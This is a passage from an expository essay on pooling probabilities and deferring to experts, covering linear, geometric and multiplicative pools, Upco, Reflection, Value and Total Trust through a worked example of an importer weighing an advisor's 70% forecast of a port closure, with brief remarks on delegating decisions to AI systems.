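The geometric pool gives 70% whether the news arrives before or after pooling. The news multiplies each party's odds by 3, the pool takes the square root of each factor, and √3 × √3 = 3, so the evidence counts once. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, identified every pooling rule for which the order doesn't matter. Dietrich and List give a practical reason to want such a rule: without one, anyone who controls when the news comes out can influence the pooled opinion.

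Their own condition, *individualwise Bayesianity*, concerns private evidence. If only the advisor learns of the court's decision, it should make no difference whether the advisor updates before pooling or the pooled opinion takes in the news afterwards:

F(P₁, P₂*) = F(P₁, P₂)*

The geometric pool now fails because it shrinks the advisor's factor of 3 to √3, giving 57% instead of 70%. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative rules pass. These rules multiply together the parties' probabilities for each outcome and a fixed function P₀, then rescale the results to sum to 1.

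To prove this, let U be the opinion that spreads probability evenly over the outcomes, and let P₀ be the result of pooling U with U. Someone who starts from U can reach any opinion P₁ by updating on evidence with likelihoods proportional to P₁. By the condition, pooling P₁ with U must then give P₀ × P₁, rescaled. Repeating the step for the other party, whose opinion is P₂, gives P₀ × P₁ × P₂, also rescaled. If P₀ is even, this is Morris's product rule, which gives 37%. If both parties started from a shared opinion, P₀ must be proportional to the reciprocal of that opinion, so that the pool returns it when neither party has learned anything. For a shared starting point of 10%, the result is again 84%.

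The table assumes that both parties have some weight.

| Rule | Unanimity | Event by event | Shared evidence | Private evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Geometric | Yes | Only on yes-or-no questions | Yes | No |
| Multiplicative | No | Only on yes-or-no questions | No | Yes |

Multiplicative rules fail on shared evidence because they count it twice. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) still say in *Opinion Pooling* that these rules satisfy external Bayesianity, but their version of the condition covers only evidence that rules out some outcomes without changing the relative probabilities of the others. Counting such evidence twice does no harm.

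Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure, but not as a way to combine what people know. They recommend geometric pooling for people with the same information, and multiplicative pooling for people who each have private information beyond a common background. The importer and the advisor have probably read some of the same newspapers and some different ones, so neither recommendation quite fits.

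### Letting the weights change

Defenders of the linear pool can argue that the 71% and the 65% differ because the weights were held fixed. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine two equally expert racegoers. One thinks a certain horse probably won yesterday, and the other thinks it probably lost. When they learn that it won, the first has turned out to be the better judge of this horse and arguably deserves more weight on today's race.

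Raiffa showed in 1968 how much more weight to give the party who thought the new evidence more likely. The importer multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given the evidence, then rescales the weights to sum to 100%. If courts refuse to intervene in 60% of the disputes that end in a closure and in 20% of the others, the importer's original forecast implied a 28% chance of the court's refusal and the advisor's implied 48%, so equal weights become 37% and 63%. With these weights, the average of the updated opinions is 71%, the same as when the importer averages the opinions before updating.

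This adjustment makes sense if each party's weight is the probability that they are the one to believe. Elkin and Pettigrew quote a case from Christensen in which two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads, and one calculates that each person owes $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen advises giving the two answers equal credence. It would be a mistake to conclude that the share is $44. The linear pool can treat forecasts of 20% and 70% the same way, as rival answers, one of which is right.

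The importer's earlier answer of 53%, which allowed for the chance that the advisor was worthless, came from this kind of reasoning. But the weight in that calculation depended on what the advisor said, whereas a linear pool fixes the weight before the forecast arrives.

### What an averager must expect

A Bayesian can sometimes justify a fixed weight. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, consider a decision maker who can't supply full likelihoods and has specified only the mean of the experts' reports. They add a consistency condition, which in effect requires the formula for the new credence to remain coherent however the reports are spread around that mean.

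Coherence requires the importer's planned credences to average to the present 20%. If the formula is a straight line, its average depends only on the average report, so knowing the mean is enough. With any curved formula, the average would also depend on how the reports are spread, which the importer hasn't specified. The new credence must therefore be

p + w(q − m)

where m is the report that the importer expects on average. When m equals p, this is the linear pool.

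Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, spells out the likelihoods that a person with one advisor must accept in order to average. They come to a likelihood ratio of

[1 − w + wq/p] / [1 − w + w(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

For the importer with equal weights, this is 2.25/0.69, or 3.3. So an importer who moves to 45% is treating the advisor as 3.3 times as likely to forecast 70% when a closure is coming as when one isn't. Moving all the way to 70% would require a ratio of 9.3.

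Averaging also requires that the importer expected the advisor to say 20% on average. That is reasonable if they think the advisor is as likely to find good news as bad, but not if they know this advisor tends to give high numbers. If the importer had expected 40%, the formula would give 20% + ½ × (70% − 40%) = 35%, and they should leave the cargo on its present route. Taking a plain average without considering what one expected to hear can therefore lead to the wrong decision, even when the weight is right.

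### Trusting each and averaging both

A second forecaster creates another problem. Someone might plan to adopt whichever forecast they hear if they hear only one, and to take a weighted average, with some weight on each, if they hear both. Gallow proves in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that no probability function allows this plan unless the person is certain that the forecasts will be identical.

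Let a and b be the two forecasts, and let α and β be their respective weights, which sum to 1. A person who has heard only a should have credence a. That credence should also equal the average of the credences they would have after hearing b as well, which is αa + β × (the b they expect, given a). These two values are equal only if the b they expect, given a, is a. By the same argument, the a they expect, given b, must be b.

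Two forecasts, a and b, that sometimes differ can't each be an unbiased guide to the other. If they were, the expected value of b given a would be a, and the expected value of a given b would be b. The expected value of a × b would then equal that of both a² and b². That would make the expected value of (a − b)² zero, so the forecasts could never differ. In practice, when one forecaster gives an unusually high number, people tend to expect a somewhat lower one from the other.

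Gallow suggests two ways to avoid the impossibility. One is to stop taking either forecast at face value when it comes alone. In Gallow's example, each forecaster says either 1/3 or 2/3, and a person can coherently average the two forecasts but moves only to 5/12 after hearing a single forecast of 1/3. The other way is to rank the forecasters and let one overrule the other. Changing the averaging formula may not be enough, because Wronski and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extend the impossibility to a larger class of pooling methods. They also examine ways to avoid it, including rules that can give an answer outside the range of the two forecasts.

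The importer can be one of the two forecasters. Before reading any newspapers, they might plan to rely on their own eventual estimate if they have only that, on the advisor's if they hear only that, and on the average if the two conflict. This plan is also incoherent. Since the advisor is better, the obvious remedy is to defer to it when the estimates conflict, or at least to accept that the importer's own estimate needed correcting even when it was the only one available.

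Romeijn recounts related objections by the philosopher Richard Bradley. One is that if several experts share a starting opinion with the principal, and the principal defers to each of them, linear pooling is consistent only when the experts' opinions are equal. Another is that a pool doesn't represent how the experts' opinions are related. A fixed weight is the same whether a second expert did new research or copied the first. *Testimony as Evidence* (Steele 2012) also judges linear averaging by whether a Bayesian could reach the same result. According to Romeijn, Steele concludes that the use of a pooling rule has to depend on the context.

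A fixed weight also fails when the advisor has decisive evidence. If the advisor has seen a signed settlement and says 0%, an importer who started at 20% and averages equally ends up at 10%. That is sensible if the advisor's forecasts of 0% are often wrong, but not if the advisor gives them only after seeing a signed settlement.

### The case for Upco

Easwaran and colleagues call their alternative to averaging *Upco*, short for "updating on the credences of others". On a yes-or-no question with one advisor, it is the same as the product rule, so it gives the importer 37%. They recommend it partly because the result of repeated averaging, like that of the contraction rule, depends on the order in which people consult their peers. In their example, someone at 30% who averages with a peer at 50% and then with one at 80% ends at 60%, but the reverse order gives 52.5%. Upco gives 63% either way.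 Pettigrew and Weisberg show in *Jeffrey Pooling* that Upco is the only standard rule for which the order makes no difference, if the person then adjusts their other beliefs to the revised opinion in a standard way.

Upco also lets agreement strengthen a belief, as in the case of the two doctors. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) gives a reason Upco works: for opinions about objective chances, it in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

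The rule matches conditioning when the advisor's chance of reporting q is proportional to q if the event happens and to 1 − q if it doesn't. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of an advisor who reports in steps of ten percentage points and says "70%" with probability 7/55 if the event happens and 3/55 if it doesn't. An importer at 20% who accepted these probabilities would expect the advisor to report 38% on average. An importer who averages the two opinions should have expected 20% on average. The importer can therefore learn something about which rule suits them by recalling what they expected the advisor to say.

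Easwaran and colleagues offer Upco only as a heuristic. The simple version suits people who have completely independent evidence and are equally reliable in responding to it. An importer who consults a better forecaster doesn't meet the second condition. For such cases, Easwaran and colleagues argue for modifying Upco instead of returning to averaging, which they consider harder to adapt.

### Equals and superiors

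A common condition on pooling rules, *non-dictatorship*, forbids rules that always set the pooled opinion equal to one particular member's. Elkin and Pettigrew find this condition plausible when the pool summarises a group's views or guides a decision that all the members are responsible for. But they accept exceptions, such as when the head of an intelligence organisation sees every report and each officer sees only a few.

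Because the importer isn't trying to be fair to their own 20%, they can drop the non-dictatorship condition and consider the linear pool that gives the advisor all the weight. This pool satisfies unanimity, event-by-event pooling and external Bayesianity, and no linear pool that gives weight to both parties satisfies all three. But evidence that only the importer has, such as a remark they heard from a foreman, would have no effect on the result. The importer's best reason for keeping some weight on their own opinion is therefore that they may know something the advisor doesn't.

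It is much harder to say how large that weight should be. Romeijn reviews several proposals. A weight might be the probability that a party's opinion is correct, but it is unclear when an opinion of 70% would count as correct. It might be a measure of past accuracy. It might also simply be a rating of trust, but that leaves open where the rating comes from.

Romeijn's method is to imagine that the advisor is almost certain, one way or the other, and ask how often it would be wrong. Suppose the importer thinks that such an advisor would miss 20% of closures and wrongly predict a closure in 5% of the other disputes. The advisor's weight is then 1 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.75, and the pooled probability is 57.5%. The importer can use the same weight for less confident forecasts, provided they really are pooling linearly.

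With a long record, the importer could estimate the weight from outcomes. In the Bayesian version of the linear pool, the weight is the slope of a regression of outcomes on the advisor's forecasts, using only disputes that the importer would have put at 20%. A weight of one half then means that closures become five percentage points more frequent for every ten points that the forecast rises. If the advisor's forecasts are calibrated even within this set, the slope is 1 and the importer should give the advisor all the weight. An equal split therefore implies that the forecasts are poorly calibrated within this set, and the importer would need some evidence to assume that about an advisor who is supposed to be much better.

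### Averaging as a safe approximation

An importer with no such record can still defend averaging as a hedge. Under the Brier score, the average of two forecasts does at least as well as picking one of them at random does on average. If the port closes, 20% scores 0.64 and 70% scores 0.09, a mean of 0.365, while 45% scores 0.3025. If it stays open, the mean is 0.265 and 45% scores 0.2025. Averaging is better by 0.0625 in both cases, a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts, and the importer doesn't have to assume anything about what either party has read. Also, if the right answer lies somewhere between 20% and 70%, a forecast of 45% is at most 25 points off.

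But picking at random is a low standard when one forecaster is known to be better. The average, 45%, is closer to the right answer than the advisor's 70% only if the right answer is below 57.5%, the midpoint between them.

The right answer may also lie outside the range of the forecasts. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that an arithmetic mean with fixed positive weights on two or more different forecasts is under-confident. For example, in the game with two coin tosses, one forecaster sees the first toss, another sees the second, and each states the probability of two heads. Each says 50% after seeing heads and 0% after seeing tails. If both say 50%, both tosses came up heads, but the average is still 50%. If only one says 50%, the other saw tails, so two heads are impossible, but the average is 25%.

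The risk of averaging depends on the probabilities the importer and the advisor started from. If their evidence is independent and they shared a starting probability between about 30% and 55%, the average of 45% is closer to the right answer than either the importer's 20% or the advisor's 70%. If they both started at 10% instead, the right answer is 84%, and the importer would do better to adopt the advisor's 70% than to average.

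## When is it coherent to adopt the advisor's probability as one's own?

The importer could adopt the advisor's 70% instead of averaging. Dawid and his co-authors showed that this is right if the advisor shares the importer's outlook and already has all the importer's evidence. Philosophers have studied the more ambitious policy of adopting an expert's probabilities on every subject, whatever they turn out to be. The expert can be a person, a program or any other source of probabilities worth following, such as the objective chances in physics.

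### Reflection

Philosophers call this policy *Reflection*. Let π stand for the principal's probabilities and P for the expert's, whatever those are. If ρ is one particular set of probabilities that the expert might have, Reflection requires, for every event A,

π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A)

The left side is the principal's credence in A on learning that the expert's probabilities are ρ. For someone who follows Reflection, the forecast *screens off* their own evidence, so once they have heard the forecast, that evidence gives them no further information about A.

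This policy fails if the expert is *modest*, meaning that it isn't certain that its own opinions are the ones to defer to. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a two-state model, whose numbers I use in the following example. An importer wants to follow the better forecaster of two analysts, Ruth and Omar, but doesn't know which that is. Ruth is 70% confident that she is the better forecaster, and Omar is 40% confident that Ruth is. The importer knows both numbers, and now learns that the better forecaster is 70% confident in Ruth. Only Ruth has that level of confidence, so the importer should be certain that she is the better forecaster, but would be only 70% confident if they followed Reflection.

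The same thing happens with any modest expert, meaning one that gives less than 100% to the statement "these opinions are the expert's". A principal who has just learned that the statement is true has to give it 100%, so the two can't agree about everything. A single advisor can also be modest. Suppose an AI system gives 65% on some runs and 75% on others, and the importer wants to follow its average over many runs. The system can't be sure of that average on any one run.

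A popular repair, *New Reflection*, first lets the expert learn what the principal has learned:

π(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A | P = ρ)

The importer now adopts the credence that Ruth would have if someone told her she was the better forecaster. She would then be certain of this, as the importer already is, which removes the contradiction. The motive is sensible because a modest expert lacks information that the principal has. The right form of such a principle may depend on the expert. In *Deference Done Right*, Pettigrew and Titelbaum (2014) compared three principles inspired by proposals about objective chance and argued that two of them face insurmountable problems when applied to other experts.

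Dorst and his co-authors object that New Reflection permits too much. Suppose that each analyst is instead 80% confident that the other is the better forecaster, while the importer is at 50%. New Reflection still holds, because both analysts and the importer would become certain of who is better on learning it. But the better forecaster gives the truth only 20%, and the importer knows this. If the importer let the better forecaster place an even $1 bet on which analyst is better, the importer would be sure to lose $1, whereas always betting on Ruth has an expected return of zero. The importer therefore obeys New Reflection while knowing that the "expert" favors the wrong answer.

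### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to let the expert's probabilities make one's decisions. They call the principle *Value*. For any set of options, let S be the policy of taking whichever option looks best by the expert's probabilities and the principal's own payoffs. The principal values the expert if, for every set of options and every option O in it,

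expected payoff of S ≥ expected payoff of O

where both expectations use the principal's present probabilities. The importer asks, before hearing any forecast, whether they would rather give the advisor power of attorney or choose for themselves.

Modest experts can pass this test. Suppose Ruth is 90% confident that she is the better forecaster, Omar is 80% confident that he is, and an importer gives each of them a 50% chance. Whichever of them is better gives the truth a higher probability than the importer does, so the importer should be happy to let the better one bet. The table compares three versions of this case for the same importer.

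| Ruth's confidence in herself | Omar's confidence in himself | Reflection | New Reflection | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| 20% | 20% | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| 90% | 80% | Fails | Holds | Holds |

In the last row, the importer gives Ruth 50% but expects the better forecaster to give her 55%, the average of 90% and 20%. This is coherent because the importer would go to 100% on hearing 90% and to 0% on hearing 20%, which average to 50%. It would be incoherent if the importer planned to adopt the forecaster's probability.

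Dorst and his co-authors also describe which modest experts anyone could value. Each opinion the expert might have must be a weighted average of what the expert would think on learning that it is the expert and the other opinions it thinks the expert might have. In the first row, Ruth's 70% meets this condition because it lies between the 100% she would reach on learning the truth and Omar's 40%. In the second row, her 20% does not, because it is below both 100% and Omar's 80%. The principal's own opinion must also be a weighted average of the opinions the expert might have. So, as with a plan to adopt the forecast outright, an importer at 20% can't defer to an advisor who they are certain will say at least 60%.

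Another argument also supports Value. If someone plans to adopt the opinions of an expert they don't value, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by offering them one set of bets before the change and another after it. Dorst and colleagues prove that no bookmaker can do this if the person does value the expert.

### Total Trust

Value compares payoffs, so it isn't directly a rule about what the importer should believe. *Simple Trust* is a first attempt at a matching rule for beliefs. Under this rule, a principal who learns that the expert's probability for an event is at least t should also have a probability of at least t. It suits a modest expert better than Reflection does. If the importer learns that the better forecaster gives Ruth *at least* 70%, the importer's own probability can rise to 100% without breaking the rule.

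But Simple Trust is too weak to guarantee good decisions. Dorst and colleagues found a counterexample by computer, with three possible states. The principal gives the states 17%, 56% and 27%. The expert's probabilities depend on which state is actual:

| Actual state | Expert's probability for state 1 | For state 2 | For state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| 2 | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 60% |

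Simple Trust holds for every event in this model. Suppose a contract pays $29 in state 1 but loses $3 in state 2 and $13 in state 3. The expert expects to gain $6.90, $0.30 or $0.60, depending on the state, and so would always sign. The principal expects to lose $0.26. The principal trusts the expert on each event separately but disagrees about the contract's expected payoff, which depends on all three states.

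*Total Trust* extends the rule to quantities. For any number X that the principal is uncertain about, such as the length of a closure in days or the profit on a contract, and for any threshold t,

E(X | E_P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

where E is the principal's estimate, in the sense of an expected value, and E_P is the expert's. The rule also works in the other direction, so that if the expert's estimate is at most t, the principal's should be at most t.

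Total Trust doesn't imply that someone who learns the expert's estimate is exactly t should also estimate t. *Bigger, Badder Bugs* (Levinstein and Spencer 2024) describes a "timid" expert whom a listener totally trusts but never agrees with. The expert forecasts a company's profits and losses, and the listener always expects a profit or loss twice as large as the one predicted. Suppose the possible predictions are losses of $1 million and $2 million and profits of the same sizes, all equally likely. On learning that the prediction is a profit of at least $1 million, the listener expects a profit of $3 million, which is above the $1 million threshold.

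### Why trusting estimates and delegating decisions are equivalent

*Deference Done Better* proves, as its main theorem, that when there are finitely many possible states, a principal totally trusts an expert if and only if the principal values the expert.

To see that Value requires Total Trust, suppose Total Trust fails for some contract because the importer expects it to be worth only $8,000 whenever the advisor estimates its worth at $10,000 or more. Let the importer choose between the contract and $9,900 in cash, and suppose the advisor's other possible estimates are all below $9,900. An advisor choosing for the importer would take the contract when its estimate was at least $10,000, and the cash otherwise. The importer expects the contract to be worth only $8,000 when the advisor would take it, so they would rather take the cash every time than let the advisor choose. Any failure of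 Total Trust allows a choice like this, with a cash offer just below the threshold.

For the converse, suppose that the importer totally trusts the expert but expects some fixed option to do better than S, the policy of following the expert. Total Trust then implies that in some possible state the expert also expects a fixed option to beat S. This can happen because a modest expert isn't certain what the expert would choose. Let m be the largest such expected advantage over S across all states and options. The option with this advantage must be the expert's favourite in that state, because the favourite has the highest expected payoff.

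The same option must also be the favourite in every state where the expert expects it to beat S by at least m. If it were not, the actual favourite would beat S by more than m. Following the expert in those states therefore means choosing that option, so its real advantage over S is zero. An importer who learned that the expert put the advantage at m or more would then estimate it at zero, which contradicts Total Trust because m is positive. This sketch assumes that the expert never has two equally good favourites, and the full proof covers ties.

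### Expecting the expert to be more accurate

Both conditions are also equivalent to a third, that the principal expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as their own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable here if, as with the Brier score, people expect to score best by stating what they actually think.

The word "every" matters, as an example adapted from Dorst and colleagues shows. The importer is at 40% and thinks the advisor is equally likely to say 90% or 40%. They think the port closes after 80% of the 90% forecasts and none of the 40% forecasts. They therefore expect the advisor to have a Brier score of 0.165, clearly better than their own 0.24. But suppose somebody offers a ticket for $85 that pays $100 if the port closes. An advisor with power of attorney would buy the ticket after saying 90%, although the importer thinks it would be worth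 only $80. The importer can therefore expect the advisor to be more accurate overall, but still expect to lose by letting it make a decision that depends on whether the probability is above 85%.

Other measures can give most of their weight to a narrow range, such as probabilities between 80% and 90%, and the importer would expect to beat the advisor on some of these measures. Requiring the importer to expect the advisor to win on every measure rules out such cases. The measures must also cover estimates of quantities. If they score only probabilities of events, the condition is equivalent to Simple Trust, as Levinstein showed in 2019.

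*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari 2023) gives a simpler proof that shows the link with decisions. It uses a measure due to Konek that covers every possible gamble. Under this measure, an opinion is inaccurate to the extent that it would lead someone to accept gambles that lose money and refuse gambles that make money. When a principal compares their own inaccuracy with the expert's, the gambles on which the two would act alike cancel out. Total Trust is just the condition that the principal expects the expert to do at least as well on the remaining gambles as they would themselves.

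### Trusting an expert on some questions only

All of this concerns experts whom the principal would follow on every question, but few advisors are like that. A person may follow the weather service on rain and ignore it on share prices. We can describe such limited trust by restricting Total Trust to quantities that depend only on the answer to one question, such as whether the port will close.

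For an expert who is certain of its own opinions, full Total Trust is equivalent to Reflection, so trusting the expert means adopting its probabilities. This equivalence fails when Total Trust is restricted to a single question. The essay *Local Trust*, which explains this work for a wider audience, shows the difference with a forecaster called Alice. She gives one of four probabilities for rain, and the listener has the following beliefs about them.

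| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before hearing her forecast, the listener gives rain a probability of 40%. If they hear that her forecast is 75%, they should move to 70%, because they think she is slightly overconfident when she says 75%. If they learn only that her forecast is *at least* 75%, they should move to exactly 75%, because her rare and perfectly reliable forecasts of 100% offset the overconfidence. Total Trust about rain therefore holds at this threshold and at the others.

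The listener would also let Alice bet for them. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains. The listener can decide without a forecast whether to buy it, let Alice decide, or hear her forecast and then decide using their own revised credence. The table gives the expected profit at three prices.

| Price of the ticket | Decide without a forecast | Let Alice decide | Hear Alice, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
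| $30 | $10.00 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| $50 | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| $72 | $0 | $1.20 | $1.87 |

At a price of $72, Alice buys after saying 75%, which the listener considers a mistake because the ticket is then worth only $70 to the listener. But she also buys after saying 100%, when it is worth the full $100, and the gain outweighs the loss. Without a forecast, the listener would not buy at that price. At $75 her gains and losses cancel exactly, so if she said 100% any less often, there would be a price at which the listener preferred not to delegate.

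A person can therefore prefer someone else's probabilities to their own without adopting them. The listener's revised credence is at least as good a guide as Alice's, which is at least as good as the listener's original credence. *Local Trust* compares this with a doctor who gives a treatment a 70% chance of working. A patient may prefer the doctor's figure to their own first guess and still improve on it using what they know of their own medical history.

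The listener in the example distrusts Alice on the reliability of her own forecasts, although a reader of the essay objected that the example doesn't seem to involve any topic on which the listener distrusts her. Suppose the $72 ticket comes with a full refund unless Alice has said 75%, so that the bet depends on her forecast as well as on the rain. If she has said 75%, Alice, who knows this, would keep the ticket and expect a $3 profit, while the listener would expect a $2 loss. An expert who is certain what its own opinions are can pass every test of this kind only if the listener would adopt each of its probabilities, so for such an expert full Total Trust reduces to Reflection.

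The importer has already heard the advisor's number, like the listener who knows that Alice said 75%. Total Trust about closures is then compatible with a wide range of answers. The importer could move from 20% to 84%, as with a timid expert, or only to 37%, if they expect forecasts above 70% to be always right and slightly more common than forecasts of exactly 70%. So an importer who would have let the advisor choose the route must still work out how far to move on hearing 70%.

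### How demanding is total trust?

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, apply these ideas to delegating decisions to AI systems, and they consider total trust rare in practice. One reason is that it covers every possible decision. In Alice's case, total trust nearly fails because of a single price. A principal who believes that an advisor's 99% forecasts come true only 97% of the time may be unable to trust the advisor totally, even if they will never face a decision that depends on the difference.

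Herrmann and his co-authors answer that a principal rarely needs so much. The principal needs the advisor to do well only on the decisions that are likely to come up. The importer has one decision, with a threshold of 40%. Delegating it makes sense if the importer expects closures at least 40% of the time when the advisor's probability is above 40%, and at most 40% of the time otherwise. An advisor who exaggerates badly at the extremes can meet both conditions.

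A principal can be right to defer to an agent on a restricted set of decisions and still disagree sharply with the agent's probabilities. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, the principal is at 50% on rain and the agent will be at either 60% or 40%. The principal thinks the agent is very underconfident, and would be certain of rain on learning that the agent was at 60%, and certain of no rain on learning that it was at 40%. Before learning the agent's number, the principal should let the agent handle any single bet on rain. But if the agent is at 60%, it will refuse to pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, while the principal, knowing that number, would be certain of a 10-cent profit. Delegating is better here than betting without the agent's number, but much worse than asking for it.

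Total trust is also fragile because it covers every topic. If the importer expects to estimate even one quantity better than the advisor, such as the loyalty of their own customers, somebody could offer a bet on it that the importer would rather decide themselves. Value then fails, however good the advisor is on strikes. The natural fix is to trust the advisor only on strikes. For a yes-or-no question, local trust and delegation each imply the other, because any choice depends on thresholds like the ticket prices above. For questions with more than two answers, Dorst and colleagues proved that delegation implies trust and conjectured the converse.

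Even the objective chances may not deserve total trust. According to Humean Supervenience, a view about the laws of nature, the chances depend entirely on what actually happens. Suppose a world's whole history is 20 coin tosses, and half land heads. The chance of heads is then plausibly 50%, which gives some probability to all 20 landing heads, in which case the chance would have been 100%. Such chances are called modest because they give some probability to the chances being different. Levinstein (2023), in *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance*, defends a trust principle that allows for modest chances, but Levinstein and Spencer later proved results that cast doubt on whether anyone could rationally give Humean chances total trust. They treat this as a problem for the Humean view, though a Humean could reply that the principle is too demanding.

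Weatherson (2026) shows in *Deference and Infinite Frames* that Total Trust does not guarantee Value when there are infinitely many possible states. In one of his cases, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. If this takes n tosses, the expert learns only that it took at least n. The expert may then choose from an infinite list of prizes, the first of which pays $2 if there was more than one toss, the second $4 if there were more than two, and so on. Given what the expert knows, it is reasonable to choose the nth prize, but that prize requires more than n tosses and so always pays nothing. A principal who totally trusts this expert would still do better by naming any prize in advance. The example needs infinitely many prizes of unlimited size, and Weatherson grants that such models may not be useful. It matters little for an importer who hears forecasts in whole percentages.

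### Deferring without a view of every possible report

A more practical objection, familiar from supra-Bayesian updating, is that the principal needs credences in advance about every possible report. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, gives the example of someone in London whose weather app shows a 30% chance of a hurricane on Thursday. They have probably never considered a hurricane in London, let alone how often the app would show 30% before one. Such cases are common because experts often raise possibilities that their listeners have never thought about.

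Bayesians sometimes reply that nobody has to do the calculation, since people might respond properly to experts without it, just as they catch balls without doing trigonometry. Roussos finds this reasonable if the aim is a theory that interprets how rational people behave, but he wants a procedure that policymakers can follow. Value makes the task somewhat easier, because an importer with one decision needs only the two credences described above, one for forecasts over 40% and one for the rest, though they must still have an opinion about both.

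Roussos proposes that the principal treat the report as a constraint on their new beliefs, much as in inertial updating. The importer sets the probability of a closure to 70% and then updates their other beliefs by *Jeffrey conditioning*, a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Suppose the importer thinks a delivery to an important customer has a 90% chance of being late if the port closes and a 10% chance otherwise. The probability of a late delivery rises from 26% (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) to 66% (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). The importer needed no credence about what the advisor would say, or even a previous credence in a closure.

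The method has two limitations. It assumes that the 90% and the 10% stay the same, which is wrong if the advisor arrived at 70% partly because the strikers plan to block the roads as well. It also applies only to an expert whom the principal has already decided to follow. Roussos intends it for cases where the report raises no doubts about the expert, and he concedes that it can't settle a disagreement between experts. A forecast more than three times their own may startle the importer, and the rule gives no way to decide whether it should lower their opinion of the advisor.

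## What changes when the advisor reasons better, not just knows more?

Adopting the advisor's 70% is easiest to justify when the advisor has all the importer's evidence and more, and weighs it as the importer would. But an AI system may also work out implications of the importer's own evidence that the importer has missed. That is a separate reason to defer and calls for a different rule.

Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes the two reasons. A *data expert* deserves deference because they have more information. An *analyst expert* deserves it because they are better at judging how strongly one fact supports another, and they may know less about the case at hand than the person asking. With π for the principal's credences and P for the expert's, as before, the rule for a data expert is Reflection, applied to a single event:

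π(A | P(A) = x) = x

If E is the evidence that the principal has and the expert lacks, the rule for an analyst expert is

π(A | P(A | E) = x) = x

The principal adopts the probability that the expert would have after learning E, the principal's extra evidence. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls such an advisor a "guru" and gives the example of someone who has been seeding the clouds. The weather forecaster doesn't know this and puts the chance of rain at 5%. The cloud-seeder should adopt the probability the forecaster would give if she knew about the seeding. A forecaster who has all the data but is drunk is the opposite case, because she has good information but poor judgement.

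The choice of rule can determine whether the importer reroutes the cargo. Suppose the advisor gives a 70% chance of a closure without knowing that a foreman told the importer most crane drivers would ignore a strike call. The importer thinks the remark halves the odds from 7/3 to 7/6, a probability of 54%. The advisor knows how often such assurances have held up in other disputes and would divide the odds by five, which gives 32%. An importer who trusts only the advisor's data stays at 54% and reroutes. One who also trusts its judgement asks, "What would your probability be if a foreman had said this?", gets 32%, and does not reroute.

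Hall regards objective chance as an analyst expert. Suppose a coin had a 50% chance of landing heads, and you have already seen it land heads. You should defer to the chance of heads given what you saw, which is 100%, rather than to the original 50%. Levinstein and Spencer state the New Principle, a rule about chance that Hall helped to develop, in this conditional form. Many accounts of deference leave out such cases. Roussos objects that the usual Bayesian formulation focuses on reports of unconditional probabilities, although experts also report conditional ones.

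Elga thinks complete deference to anyone's judgement is rarely reasonable. He would believe a weather forecaster who was confident of snow, but would conclude she was crazy if she were confident that it would rain eggplants. People also can't be certain of their own ability to pick good advisors, so even a perfect advisor would not deserve absolute trust.

### Calculations the principal cannot do

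If the importer gives the advisor all their evidence before asking, P(A | E) equals P(A), and both rules lead to 70%. But the importer learns from a data expert that further evidence exists, whereas they learn from an analyst expert with exactly the same evidence that their own 20% was a poor reading of it.

Standard Bayesian theory has trouble representing the second lesson. It can describe a principal who considers another person's starting opinions wiser than their own. But a coherent agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so it already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. If the advisor has merely worked out a consequence of facts that both parties accept, reporting it cannot change a coherent principal's mind.

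Suppose a one-day strike is now certain, and the port will stay open only if management can cover every safety post with staff who aren't striking. The importer has the staff list and the rules on qualifications and rest hours. These documents determine whether a workable roster exists, but finding out means searching millions of combinations. The importer puts the chance that there is no roster, and hence that the port will close, at 20%, although a coherent importer would put it at either 0% or 100%.

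The advisor has the same documents as the importer, runs a search and reports that it found no roster. If it had found one, it could have shown it to the importer, who could have checked it against the rules in a few minutes, but the importer has to trust a report that none was found. Suppose the search misses an existing roster 10% of the time. The advisor is then certain to report finding none if no roster exists, and has a 10% chance of reporting this if one does. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the importer's odds that no roster exists rise from 1/4 to 5/2, a probability of 71%.

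This is an ordinary update on a signal, like the update on the strike ballot. To make it, the importer has to treat this roster as a random draw from similar problems, 20% of which have no solution. Otherwise, one of the two hypotheses contradicts the documents, and no probability conditional on it makes sense. Treating the roster this way leaves the importer exploitable. Before the report, a bookmaker who had solved the problem could have sold them an $80 ticket that pays $100 if a roster exists, knowing from the importer's documents that it would pay nothing. Theorists who defend coherence with betting arguments regard such a loss as a sign of irrationality, but the importer could have avoided it only by refusing to bet or by doing the calculation.

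The signal approach needs care when the importer's 20% is more than a base rate. If the 20% comes only from a poorer reading of the same file the advisor read, multiplying would count the file twice, and the importer should adopt the advisor's probability instead.

### Trusting one's own later calculations

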